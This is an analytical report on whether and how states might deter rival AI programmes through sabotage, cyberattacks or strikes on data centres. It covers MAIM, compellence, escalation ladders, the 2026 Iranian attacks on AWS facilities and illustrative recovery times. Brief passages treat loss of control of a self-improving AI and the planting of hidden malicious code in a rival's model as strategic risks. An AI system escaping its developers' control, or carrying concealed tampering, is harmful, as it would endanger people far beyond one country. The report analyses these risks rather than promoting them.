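# Deterring a Rival's AI Programme: Threats of Escalation and Strategic Ambiguity

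## What does it mean to deter a rival's AI programme?

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade another party not to act by making it expect failure, or harm that outweighs the gain. Strategists developed most of its theory during the Cold War, when the aim was to prevent a military attack. More recently, writers on AI and national security have asked whether one state could deter another from building certain kinds of AI by threatening sabotage, military strikes or wider conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states hold back because rivals would disable any AI project that threatened their survival.

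In this report, the threatening state is the one that makes the threat, and the developing state is the one running the AI programme that the threatening state wants to stop. One government can be both, as the United States and China would each be under MAIM.

An AI programme is harder to deter than an invasion, which is a single, visible act at a particular time. The programme involves years of work at many sites. Much of that work is also useful for ordinary business, and a good deal of it has already happened.

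### Military AI and recursion

The threatening state might want to deter its rival from pursuing either military AI or recursion. Military AI includes weapons that pick and attack targets on their own, software that sifts intelligence, and systems that advise commanders or pass on their orders. Recursion is AI research and development carried out wholly by AI systems that design their successors.

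Most military AI gives a state an ordinary advantage, as better radar once did. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and, with care, to bring AI into command and control. They reserve the threat of sabotage for projects that could overturn the balance of power. Some of the weapons they imagine would do great damage without weakening nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Others would undermine a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as sensors that locate submarines, AI that finds mobile missile launchers, or a missile shield good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A state that could no longer retaliate would have very little bargaining power. Its rival would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states could no longer resist it militarily.

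Recursion frightens strategists because it might produce many such weapons, one after another. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. With 10,000 copies, it would do the work of a million researchers. They base their argument on a much smaller figure, a tenfold speedup of the whole process, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. This might lead to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. All of this is a projection, which they distinguish from present-day research, in which AI assists.

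A state has two reasons to fear a rival's recursion. The rival might keep control of what it built and gain a decisive strategic advantage, or it might lose control of its system, which would cause harm beyond its own borders. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed. That is their judgement and has not been tested by experiment, but a government could be alarmed by the risk even if it thought loss of control unlikely.

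The state developing the AI therefore has trouble reassuring other states. Proving that its safeguards work makes them less afraid of an accident but more afraid of being dominated, and promising to use the AI peacefully doesn't address their fear of an accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the danger of an accident would restrain a state developing AI without threats from abroad, even though its own people would be among the victims. They recall that before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and they fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid falling behind.

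The two targets are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to forestall smarter-than-human AI altogether, points out that the capabilities of the most advanced models improve together. A model trained to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its makers intended.

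### Telling a rival not to start, and telling it to stop

A state that threatens a rival over its AI programme would often be practising "compellence" rather than deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the term for threats that make an adversary do something, or undo it, and reserved "deterrence" for threats that keep an adversary from starting something. A state that mines its border and waits is practising deterrence. President Eisenhower used compellence in 1956, when he applied economic and diplomatic pressure to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations in Egypt.

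In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence by timing and initiative. If I park my car across your road, I need only sit there, and you decide whether to collide. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop, which is harder to arrange. Compellence also needs a deadline, because without one the other side can always comply tomorrow. The demand must also specify how much is required, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is a complete instruction.

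Strategists usually consider compellence harder than deterrence. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, adds that pride is one reason, because a government that gives in to a compellent threat does so in public, while one that was deterred can claim it never meant to act. She cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who concluded from five empirical studies that compellence works only about 35 per cent of the time. A comparable figure for deterrence is hard to produce because when nothing happens, nobody can be sure that the threat was the cause, which is also why deterred governments can save face. So the claim that compellence is harder rests more on logic than on a comparison of success rates.

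Schelling considered a case close to that of an AI programme when he wrote about threats meant to stop something the opponent is already doing. Such a threat, he wrote, has some of the character of compellence, because the opponent must change course and the threatening side may have to make the first move. He thought this was manageable when the activity is discrete, like spy flights over one's territory, because "none at all" is a clear demand. Support for insurgents was harder to handle because it is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI research looks much more like support for insurgents than like spy flights.

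Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence then depends largely on where the threatening state draws its red line, the act or level of progress that is said to trigger the response. Demanding that the developing state never hand its AI research over entirely to machines is deterrence, because the state only has to keep refraining from something. Demanding that it shut down its largest AI laboratories is compellence by any definition. But if a programme moves towards full automation a little at a time, the first kind of demand gradually becomes the second, and there may be no day on which it changes from "don't" to "stop". Schelling used the term salami tactics for advances made in steps too small to justify the threatened response. Ordinary progress in AI has the same effect, even if the developing state doesn't intend it.

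The developing state would also have to keep its programme halted. Schelling noted that when compliance means good behaviour over a long period, the side making the demand needs a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to repeat the punishment.

The state developing the AI needs assurance, a credible promise that it will not be harmed if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping is safe. A government that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back, and some reason to hurry or to move the work somewhere harder to find.

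### Making the project fail, and making the rival pay

Threats also differ in what they would do to the state developing AI. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the unwanted action fail, as when a country arms an ally heavily enough to repel an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm whether or not the action succeeds, as when a country promises economic sanctions on an invader. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out this distinction in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*, and Torsvoll (2017), in a review of the book, credits him with being the first to see it.

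For AI, denial would mean threatening to spoil the project by corrupting a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or wrecking the chips it runs on. Punishment would mean threatening things that the state building the AI values for other reasons, such as its trade or its armed forces. MAIM starts with denial and moves to punishment, because its escalation ladder, a series of responses ranked from mild to severe, begins with covert sabotage and ends with hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

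Some of the classic theorists thought denial more persuasive than punishment. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, gives their reasons. An adversary can see troops and fortifications, but it has to guess whether another state intends to punish it. Carrying out a punishment also risks escalation, while forces already in place are evidence of will. Not much of this carries over to AI. The threatening state cannot place troops between a rival and an algorithm. To deny the rival AI, it has to damage something inside the rival's country, and a missile strike on a data centre is an attack on the homeland whether theorists call it denial or punishment.

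For deterrence to work, the rival must also know about the threat. Schelling distinguished coercion, which works through the other side's decisions, from brute force, which does not depend on them. A state that secretly ruins a rival's training run and makes it look like a software fault may delay the rival without deterring it.

If the threat fails and the threatening state carries it out, the attack will usually be preventive, meaning that it is intended to stop a danger expected later. A preemptive attack answers a danger thought imminent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War of Fog*, an editorial from the years of George W. Bush's presidency, cites Israel's 1967 attack on the Arab armies massed against it as an example of preemption and Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as an example of prevention. The difference matters legally because preemption has a recognised, if contested, place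 in international law, while prevention has a much weaker claim. A half-built data centre does not pose an imminent danger. The threatening state could make a better case for preemption if a recursion had begun and it believed superintelligence was close, but an attack at that point might come too late.

### Seven conditions and four questions

MIRI drew on the deterrence literature to make a checklist, and then held MAIM up against it. In the terms used here, a threat against an AI programme should work if:

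1. the developing state cannot reach what the threatening state fears without crossing the red line;
2. the threatening state can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. the developing state believes the threatening state able to carry out the response;
5. the developing state believes it willing to;
6. the threatened cost is larger than the net gain from going ahead;
7. the developing state's leaders respond to costs and benefits, if not with perfect rationality then at least enough for the threat to register.

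These conditions can be restated as four simpler questions. Can the threat stop the programme? This is the fourth condition, capability, and it also affects the sixth, because sabotage that only delays a project harms the developing state far less than sabotage that ends it. Can the threatening state detect the trigger? The first three conditions all concern the red line, and MIRI regards them as MAIM's main weakness. Would the threatening state carry out the threat, given what it would suffer in return? Would the rival yield? That depends on how much it wants the prize and how it weighs the risk.

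The conditions on capability and will are met when the other side believes that the threatening state can carry out its threat and would do so. This belief is called credibility, and a convincing bluff can create it. A cyberweapon that nobody knows about cannot deter, however destructive it is, which is a problem for states that plan to rely on secret sabotage tools, because revealing a tool helps the target defend against it.

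The list omits assurance, which MIRI mentions only at the end, as a subject for further research, though Schelling treated it as half of every threat. It belongs under the fourth question, because a rival that expects to suffer even if it complies will not yield.

RAND reviewed the literature and 39 American efforts since 1945 to protect other countries from attack, and found a similar set of factors but in a different order. It put the adversary's motivation first. Weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter, while intensely motivated ones, with a sense of threat close to paranoia, can be impossible to deter. The cases are conventional attacks on territory, so the finding applies to AI programmes only by analogy. If it does apply, a government that sees superintelligence as a matter of survival would be among the hardest to deter.

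### Strategic ambiguity

Governments sometimes choose not to meet the third condition, a clearly communicated line. Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving unclear what would trigger a response, what the response would be, or whether it would come at all. Schelling gave two reasons for keeping an enemy guessing. It may prepare its defences less well, and it may worry more.

A government might leave the trigger unclear by announcing that it will not tolerate "destabilising" AI projects without saying which ones it means. It might leave the response unclear by naming full automation of AI research as its red line but promising only "serious consequences", which could mean anything from sanctions to missiles. Or it might leave its willingness to act unclear, so that the rival knows the line and can guess at the response but cannot tell whether any response would come. Taiwan is the familiar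 example of unclear willingness. Everyone understands that the United States wants to prevent a Chinese invasion, but it does not say for certain that it would fight.

Strategic ambiguity is deliberate, unlike the vagueness of a government that has not decided where its red line is. The two may look identical from abroad, so a rival might be deterred by a government that is merely undecided. It might just as easily conclude that a deliberately ambiguous government is undecided, and continue its AI programme.

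Whether ambiguity helps also depends on what the threatening state is demanding. Biddle says that some vagueness can occasionally be useful in deterrence, but that compellence can depend heavily on precision. A developing state that has not yet begun a recursion can respond to a vague threat by staying well clear of anything that might provoke the threatening state, but one whose laboratories are already running needs to know which of them to close.

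## What threats have been proposed, and by whom?

Before MAIM appeared in March 2025, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested that the United States launch a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, thought this would invite an attack. They imagined the project gathering AI chips and top researchers in a desert compound that satellites could easily observe. They argued that China would not sit idle while the United States worked towards lasting supremacy, or risked losing control of its system in the attempt.

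They also rejected two other strategies. One would place no restrictions on AI developers, which they thought would help hostile states and terrorists. The other was a voluntary moratorium, which they expected to fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and because no government could verify that the others had stopped. Their own strategy combines deterrence of rival states through MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and with ordinary economic and military competition.

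It extends China's imagined reaction to every great power, so that each would sabotage a rival's bid for monopoly before the bid could succeed. Governments that understood this would stop seeking a monopoly, which might lead to a stalemate that delayed superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the world as well as a policy. They call it "the default regime" because large AI projects are already fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, and other governments already have a motive to do so. In their view, states don't have to sign a treaty for it to work, but they do have to recognise the position they are in.

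A government may be able to wreck a rival's laboratory without having decided that it would, and the rival may not know it is exposed. Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to recognise this, since they write that MAIM can describe the superpowers' situation "once MAIM is common knowledge". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the argument as a forecast of what great powers will come to fear and do. That reading is safer, because a forecast can turn out right even if no government has yet made the threat.

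### From espionage to wider hostilities

The proposed escalation ladder starts with espionage, partly because a saboteur needs to know what to target. It then has three thresholds: from spying to covert sabotage, from covert to open sabotage, and from cyberattack to physical force.

| Stage | What the threatening state would do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Watch the developers' communications, devices and sites |
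| Covert sabotage | Steal models, or quietly spoil the training of new ones |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupt data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Physical strikes | Attack data centres or power plants with missiles or other weapons |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want governments to develop more ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that an alarmed leader has an option short of missiles. The highest stage is for "dire circumstances" and leads into nuclear powers' existing escalation ladders.

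### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this arrangement to last without deliberate effort. They propose that states agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that both would stay vulnerable. They consider fortification extremely expensive anyway, but worry that even a rumour of it could convince a rival that a bid for monopoly had begun. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND instead propose making the AI industry more resilient.

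Data centres should also be built far from cities, as missile silos are, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. Governments should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge. Otherwise, a state might mistake a limited cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. Chip smuggling also matters, because clear warnings will do little to restrain an extremist group or a reckless regime that has acquired a large stock of AI chips.

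The remaining measure is inspection. A state under threat of sabotage has a reason to show outsiders that a data centre only runs consumer services, which gives them less reason to attack indiscriminately. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which governments allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also speculate that AI systems could do the inspecting. Such a system would examine code and commands on site and release only a verdict on compliance, whereas a human inspector might leave with trade secrets.

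These measures are meant to make the standoff bearable for a while, but Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want it to last for decades. They hope that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI will accept verification to escape the threat of sabotage.

### Acting first instead of retaliating

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAD, each side threatens to respond after the other uses nuclear weapons, which both already have.

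MAIM concerns the building of superintelligence, which neither side has yet. A state must respond before its rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it might no longer be able to. MAIM therefore depends on a willingness to strike first, which MAD discourages. It also relies more on judgement, because a nuclear power can wait for proof of an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM has to act on an estimate of what an unfinished project will become.

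The threatened harm is also smaller than under MAD, because most of the MAIM ladder puts an AI project at risk rather than a whole society, and a determined government might accept that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a vulnerability that the superpowers share in addition to MAD, so any attack on a data centre would take place between states that could still destroy each other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM a "sort of hyperactive" MAD, with a constant danger of preemptive action.

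Critics soon objected that MAIM lacked features that had made MAD work, such as certain retaliation and a clear idea of who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that MAIM needs neither. A state would disable a rival's project when it saw an imminent threat, rather than retaliate after an attack. The developing state would have reason to hold back if it expected sabotage, even if it could not identify the saboteur.

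The point about attribution holds for simple denial, because a government that expects sabotage to ruin its project has little reason to continue, even if it doesn't know which rival will be responsible. But sabotage it did not detect would not deter it, and Hendrycks and his original co-authors had recommended covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. The attacker's identity matters more when the attack is meant to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, but the rival can hardly negotiate over that line without knowing who set it.

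They also changed the proposal's legal framing. The March version used the term "preventive sabotage", while the September essay calls it preemption, which is easier to defend in law, and compares it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They were responding to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A threat can be both and still be self-defence, so the disagreement is about whether an unfinished AI project is aggression.

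Another dispute was over the premise that one country could gain a decisive lead in AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted it, pointing out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn a short lead into an insurmountable one, and quoted the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to show that AI companies are planning for it. The quotations are good evidence of what the companies intend, but weaker evidence that a recursion would produce such a lead. A frightened government might still act before knowing whether it would.

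The restatement also set a lower standard for success, under which MAIM could be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival might choose less dangerous methods than a recursion, or divert money from research to protecting its project. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that in practice no state would pursue dominance at all costs against this kind of resistance. They add that the threat can work without a precise red line, and that some ambiguity may help.

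### Who would threaten whom

The United States and China are the obvious pair, and under MAIM either could threaten the other's project. In the desert compound example, China threatens an American project. But the threat does not have to be strictly mutual. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. A state developing AI would therefore have to satisfy even the most nervous rival capable of sabotage, and an understanding between Washington and Beijing might not be enough.

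Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their best models. A state that is far behind has little AI of its own to lose, so MAIM's threat of retaliation against its AI would restrain it less. Allies might also become alarmed, because AI that went out of control while improving itself would endanger them as much as anyone else.

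Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let states disable AI projects together instead of each acting alone. They do not develop the idea, and they leave open what would happen if governments disagreed about switching a project off. Such a mechanism would be closer to enforcing an agreement than to the standoff they call the default.

### Airstrikes to enforce a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed enforcement of that kind in 2023. He wanted a worldwide end to large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI system, which would be lowered as training methods became more efficient. Governments would track all sales of the chips used for training and immediately agree to stop the banned training from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should be willing to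 destroy the cluster by airstrike. He argued that they should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict between nations.

Yudkowsky's plan and MAIM both include airstrikes, but for different purposes. MAIM is meant to preserve a balance of power, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to keep competing in AI below the red line. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent human extinction and told governments not to treat the matter as a contest between nations. His limits would also apply to the states enforcing them, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

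Unlike MAIM, his proposal would therefore assure a country that complied that its rivals had accepted the same restrictions, provided that everyone could check. His red line is also a physical object, a large cluster of chips, which is a more definite thing to forbid than the complete automation of research. But it would forbid many more projects. The United States and China would have to shut down their own leading AI work before they could threaten anyone else's on these terms.

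The two camps agree on more than their aims suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because they think states would break such a treaty "without the threat of force".

MIRI later considered a version much closer to MAIM. In a 2025 research agenda, it described four ways the world might govern advanced AI. In one of them, "threat of sabotage", AI progresses slowly because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects and sometimes do. MIRI thought this situation would be unstable, and preferred that governments build the means to halt dangerous AI development by international agreement.

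### *Superpowers and AGI*

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Stokes, a former Obama administration official, defines AGI as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. This is a lower threshold than superintelligence, so a government that treated AGI as its red line would have to act earlier than MAIM requires.

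CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends a scenario exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. The summary of recommendations does not mention bombing, but Stokes discusses it elsewhere, in passages that journalists quoted widely. In one, reproduced in Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), he says that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He lists missiles and bombs last, as the "most dangerous" option with the greatest risk of escalation.

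The order resembles that of the MAIM ladder, and the warnings are Stokes's own. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the last item as his advice. The article also presents him as believing AGI is inevitable, but he assumes it for the sake of analysis and declines to predict whether or when it will come.

Stokes is more doubtful than Hendrycks about the value of a breakthrough. CNAS summarises his view that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to apply the technology usefully and at a reasonable cost. He also finds that China's AI community does not treat AGI as its guiding aim in the way that Silicon Valley does. If he is right on both counts, a strike would risk war to prevent an advantage that might be modest and that China might not be seeking. His other, less violent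 recommendations are that the United States open diplomatic channels with China on AI and prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets there first.

Such an exercise is contingency planning, and Stokes does not speak for the American government. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times nevertheless responded with *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, which described talk of using force against civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons. It cited the career of Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS and later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, as a reason to worry that such ideas might become official policy.

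### What governments have said

That worry suggests that Global Times did not think they were already official. All the proposals above came from people outside government. Hendrycks and colleagues infer MAIM from the interests of states and cite no government that has publicly threatened to disable a rival's AI project. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledged that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". They did cite American generals on the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but that concerns an attack on the United States, not a rival's research.

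As of early October 2026, no writer in this debate cites an example of a government officially threatening to attack another's AI programme unless it holds back. An official may still have made such a threat in private, or in a statement that these writers did not cite. The best-documented official contact is a meeting in Beijing in May 2026 where, according to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

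These writers also give no example of a government threatening a rival specifically over its military AI. Even the unofficial proposals mostly don't target it. Under MAIM, states would tolerate ordinary AI-enabled weapons, and Yudkowsky's plan would restrict armed forces only because its limits on training apply to everyone.

Iran has come closest to threatening AI infrastructure, and it did so during a war. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another in Bahrain suffered damage. The Intercept (2026) describes the attacks as retaliation for the American and Israeli bombardment of Iran, and as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Moffet and Travers (2026) report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

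On 31 March, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target a list of American companies. According to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, the list included Microsoft, Google and Meta, which develop AI models; Nvidia, which designs AI chips; and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Iran was trying to hurt an enemy it was already fighting, and the reported threat did not depend on how far American AI research had advanced, although a state that wanted to slow American AI would also target some of these companies.

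## Could sabotage or strikes stop an AI programme?

Iran has shown that a state can damage data centres in another country. But damage alone is not enough for deterrence by denial, because a government that expects to lose only a few months can plan for the delay and carry on.

An AI programme needs chips, the buildings and electricity to run them, trained models, and people who know how to make the next model. Missiles can destroy chips and buildings. Hackers can steal a model or tamper with it, but they would struggle to erase every copy. The know-how is the hardest to remove. Delaney lists assassinating leading researchers among the attacks China might consider, but the researchers' colleagues would still have the code and the experience of building the last model.

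### Why an AI programme might be easy to damage

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI programmes are vulnerable partly because they depend on a few enormous sites. Developers keep the chips for a training run close together because they constantly exchange results, which is faster over short distances. Such a site also needs a lot of power and cooling, so an attacker can stop the work by cutting off either, without reaching the chips.

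Keeping a data centre's location secret may offer little protection. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, and warned that it was a potential target. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*).

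A government could put its data centres underground instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A site that takes two years to build above ground would take six to ten years underground, which is a long time for a government trying to get ahead of its rivals.

Replacing lost chips could also be difficult. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced AI chips, and an enemy might block deliveries. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this supply chain fragile. They also think AI laboratories have weak security, which would help a foreign intelligence service steal models or spoil a training run. They assert both points without testing them. Outsiders can easily confirm that chipmaking is concentrated, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a hostile state could ruin a well-guarded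 training run.

Delaney also considers computing power "very centralized" and fairly easy to sabotage. He says defending it would take the United States a lot of time, effort and money, which might let China catch up.

### Why the damage might not last

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI programmes rather than stop them. During a training run, developers track the model's performance closely and save copies of it. If someone corrupts the run, the developers will probably notice, perhaps after some delay, and restart from the last good copy, losing only the work done since that copy was saved.

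Subtler tampering might be harder to undo. Delaney suggests China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The developers might not know which of their saved copies to trust, and the armed forces might refuse to use any of them. The United States could still build a powerful model, but would have more trouble using it to gain military dominance.

Destroying the hardware thoroughly with a cyberattack would also be difficult. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. MIRI points out that even this successful attack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work against more varied targets, because several organisations run different kinds of chip in many places. Once one organisation noticed the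 attack, the others could protect their chips with a measure as simple as turning off the power.

This one case shows that a cyberweapon can work as designed and still miss most of its targets. But a single case from more than fifteen years ago isn't enough to predict how well a modern attack would do, especially one on the electricity supply that thousands of chips share.

### How many targets would an attacker have to hit?

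Missiles have a similar problem. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The paper restates objections to MAIM that he, Rehman and Mueller made for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, support him if the aim is to destroy most of a country's AI industry. In July 2026, Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centres worldwide, some still under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Their combined capacity equalled about 12 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. This was roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power, so an attacker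 who destroyed every site would leave nearly three quarters intact.

The number of large targets is also growing. By 18 November, Epoch was tracking 96 of the largest sites, 76 of them operating, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Some of the increase may come from Epoch finding sites it had missed.

Many data centres are close together, which could help an attacker. TechRadar's *Northern Virginia still leads global data center capacity* cites Synergy Research Group figures on hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities that run cloud services as well as AI. Twenty regions contain 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity, and Northern Virginia alone has nearly 12%. An attack on the electricity supply there might disable many sites at once. But about 250 data centres are in a single county close to Washington, and they serve much of the ordinary economy, so it would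 be hard to present an attack on them as a limited response to an AI project.

The task would be much smaller if the attacker wanted to stop one project and knew which sites it used, because it might have to hit only a few sites. The developing state would then have to move the project elsewhere, perhaps by taking over chips that were running commercial services. Mazarr's objection is therefore stronger against a plan to keep a whole country from building advanced AI than against a plan to interrupt its leading laboratory.

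An American attacker would also have fewer very large targets than a Chinese one. Liang reports that China had only three of the 60 or so sites in the July count. China may keep more of its computing power in smaller facilities, or it may have less of it.

### Training a model across several sites

A state developing AI could make its programme harder to attack through distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together. Each site typically works on different data, and the sites combine their results over long-distance links. These links are slower than the connections inside a building, so engineers try to reduce how often the sites communicate.

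Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centres. This shows that a leading developer does not need a single giant site, though Google was using its own fast network in peacetime. It is less clear how well a training run would survive if an enemy were destroying sites and cutting cables. Delaney mentions distributed training as one way for the United States to continue under attack, but does not estimate how much this would slow training.

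Parts of a recursion might be easier to disperse than an ordinary training run, because copies of an AI researcher working on separate problems do not have to share a building. They would still need a lot of computing power for their experiments and for training their successor.

### What happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March 2026 give some idea of how long physical damage lasts. AWS rents out computing power and storage. It divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails.

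The attacks on 1 March disabled two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Several large banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption. The third Emirati zone kept running at first, though Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* notes that some of its services were also affected.

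A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, making the whole region unavailable. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first attacks, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three Emirati zones, and that it was still working on the other two (Reuters, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers permanently lost their data.

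After the first strike, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region failed. An AI developer could also move its models, which are easy to copy, but it would have more trouble finding enough spare chips to continue a large training run.

The attacks show that a few strikes can put a commercial data centre out of action for more than half a year. AWS had prepared for one zone to fail, and said that the damage went beyond what its services were "designed to withstand". But these were cloud facilities within reach of Iranian drones, in countries much weaker than the United States or China. The reports describe the loss of banking and other online services, and do not mention any interruption to the training of advanced AI. The attacks are therefore poor evidence about whether one great power could hit enough of another's sites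 to stop its AI programme.

The attacks also changed what the UAE plans to build. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The single 26-square-kilometre site will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The new design includes air defences and may also include blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling.

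Reuters could not determine how this would affect the cost or the schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. The episode suggests that a government under attack may choose to spread out and protect its data centres, without burying all of them, before it considers giving them up. It was not a test of deterrence, however, because Iran had not demanded that the UAE stop building AI.

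### An illustration of how long an attack would delay a programme

An illustrative calculation helps to distinguish a setback from a defeat. Suppose that a programme's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues (2025) found for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. If an attack destroys part of it and the rest keeps growing at the same rate, it will return to its old size in log(1/*r*) ÷ log(*g*) years, where *r* is the fraction that survives and *g* is the yearly growth factor.

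The answer is about nine months (0.76 years) if half survives and about two and a half years if only a tenth does.

Faster growth would shorten the delay. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch's estimates in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the combined peak computing power of AI chips grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, close to the rate in the illustration. Their capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Epoch expects growth in that capacity to slow, because much of it came from a new generation of Nvidia chips.

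| Growth used in the illustration | Recovery after losing half | Recovery after losing nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (leading AI supercomputers) | 9 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 3.3-fold a year (world AI computing capacity) | 7 months | 1 year 11 months |
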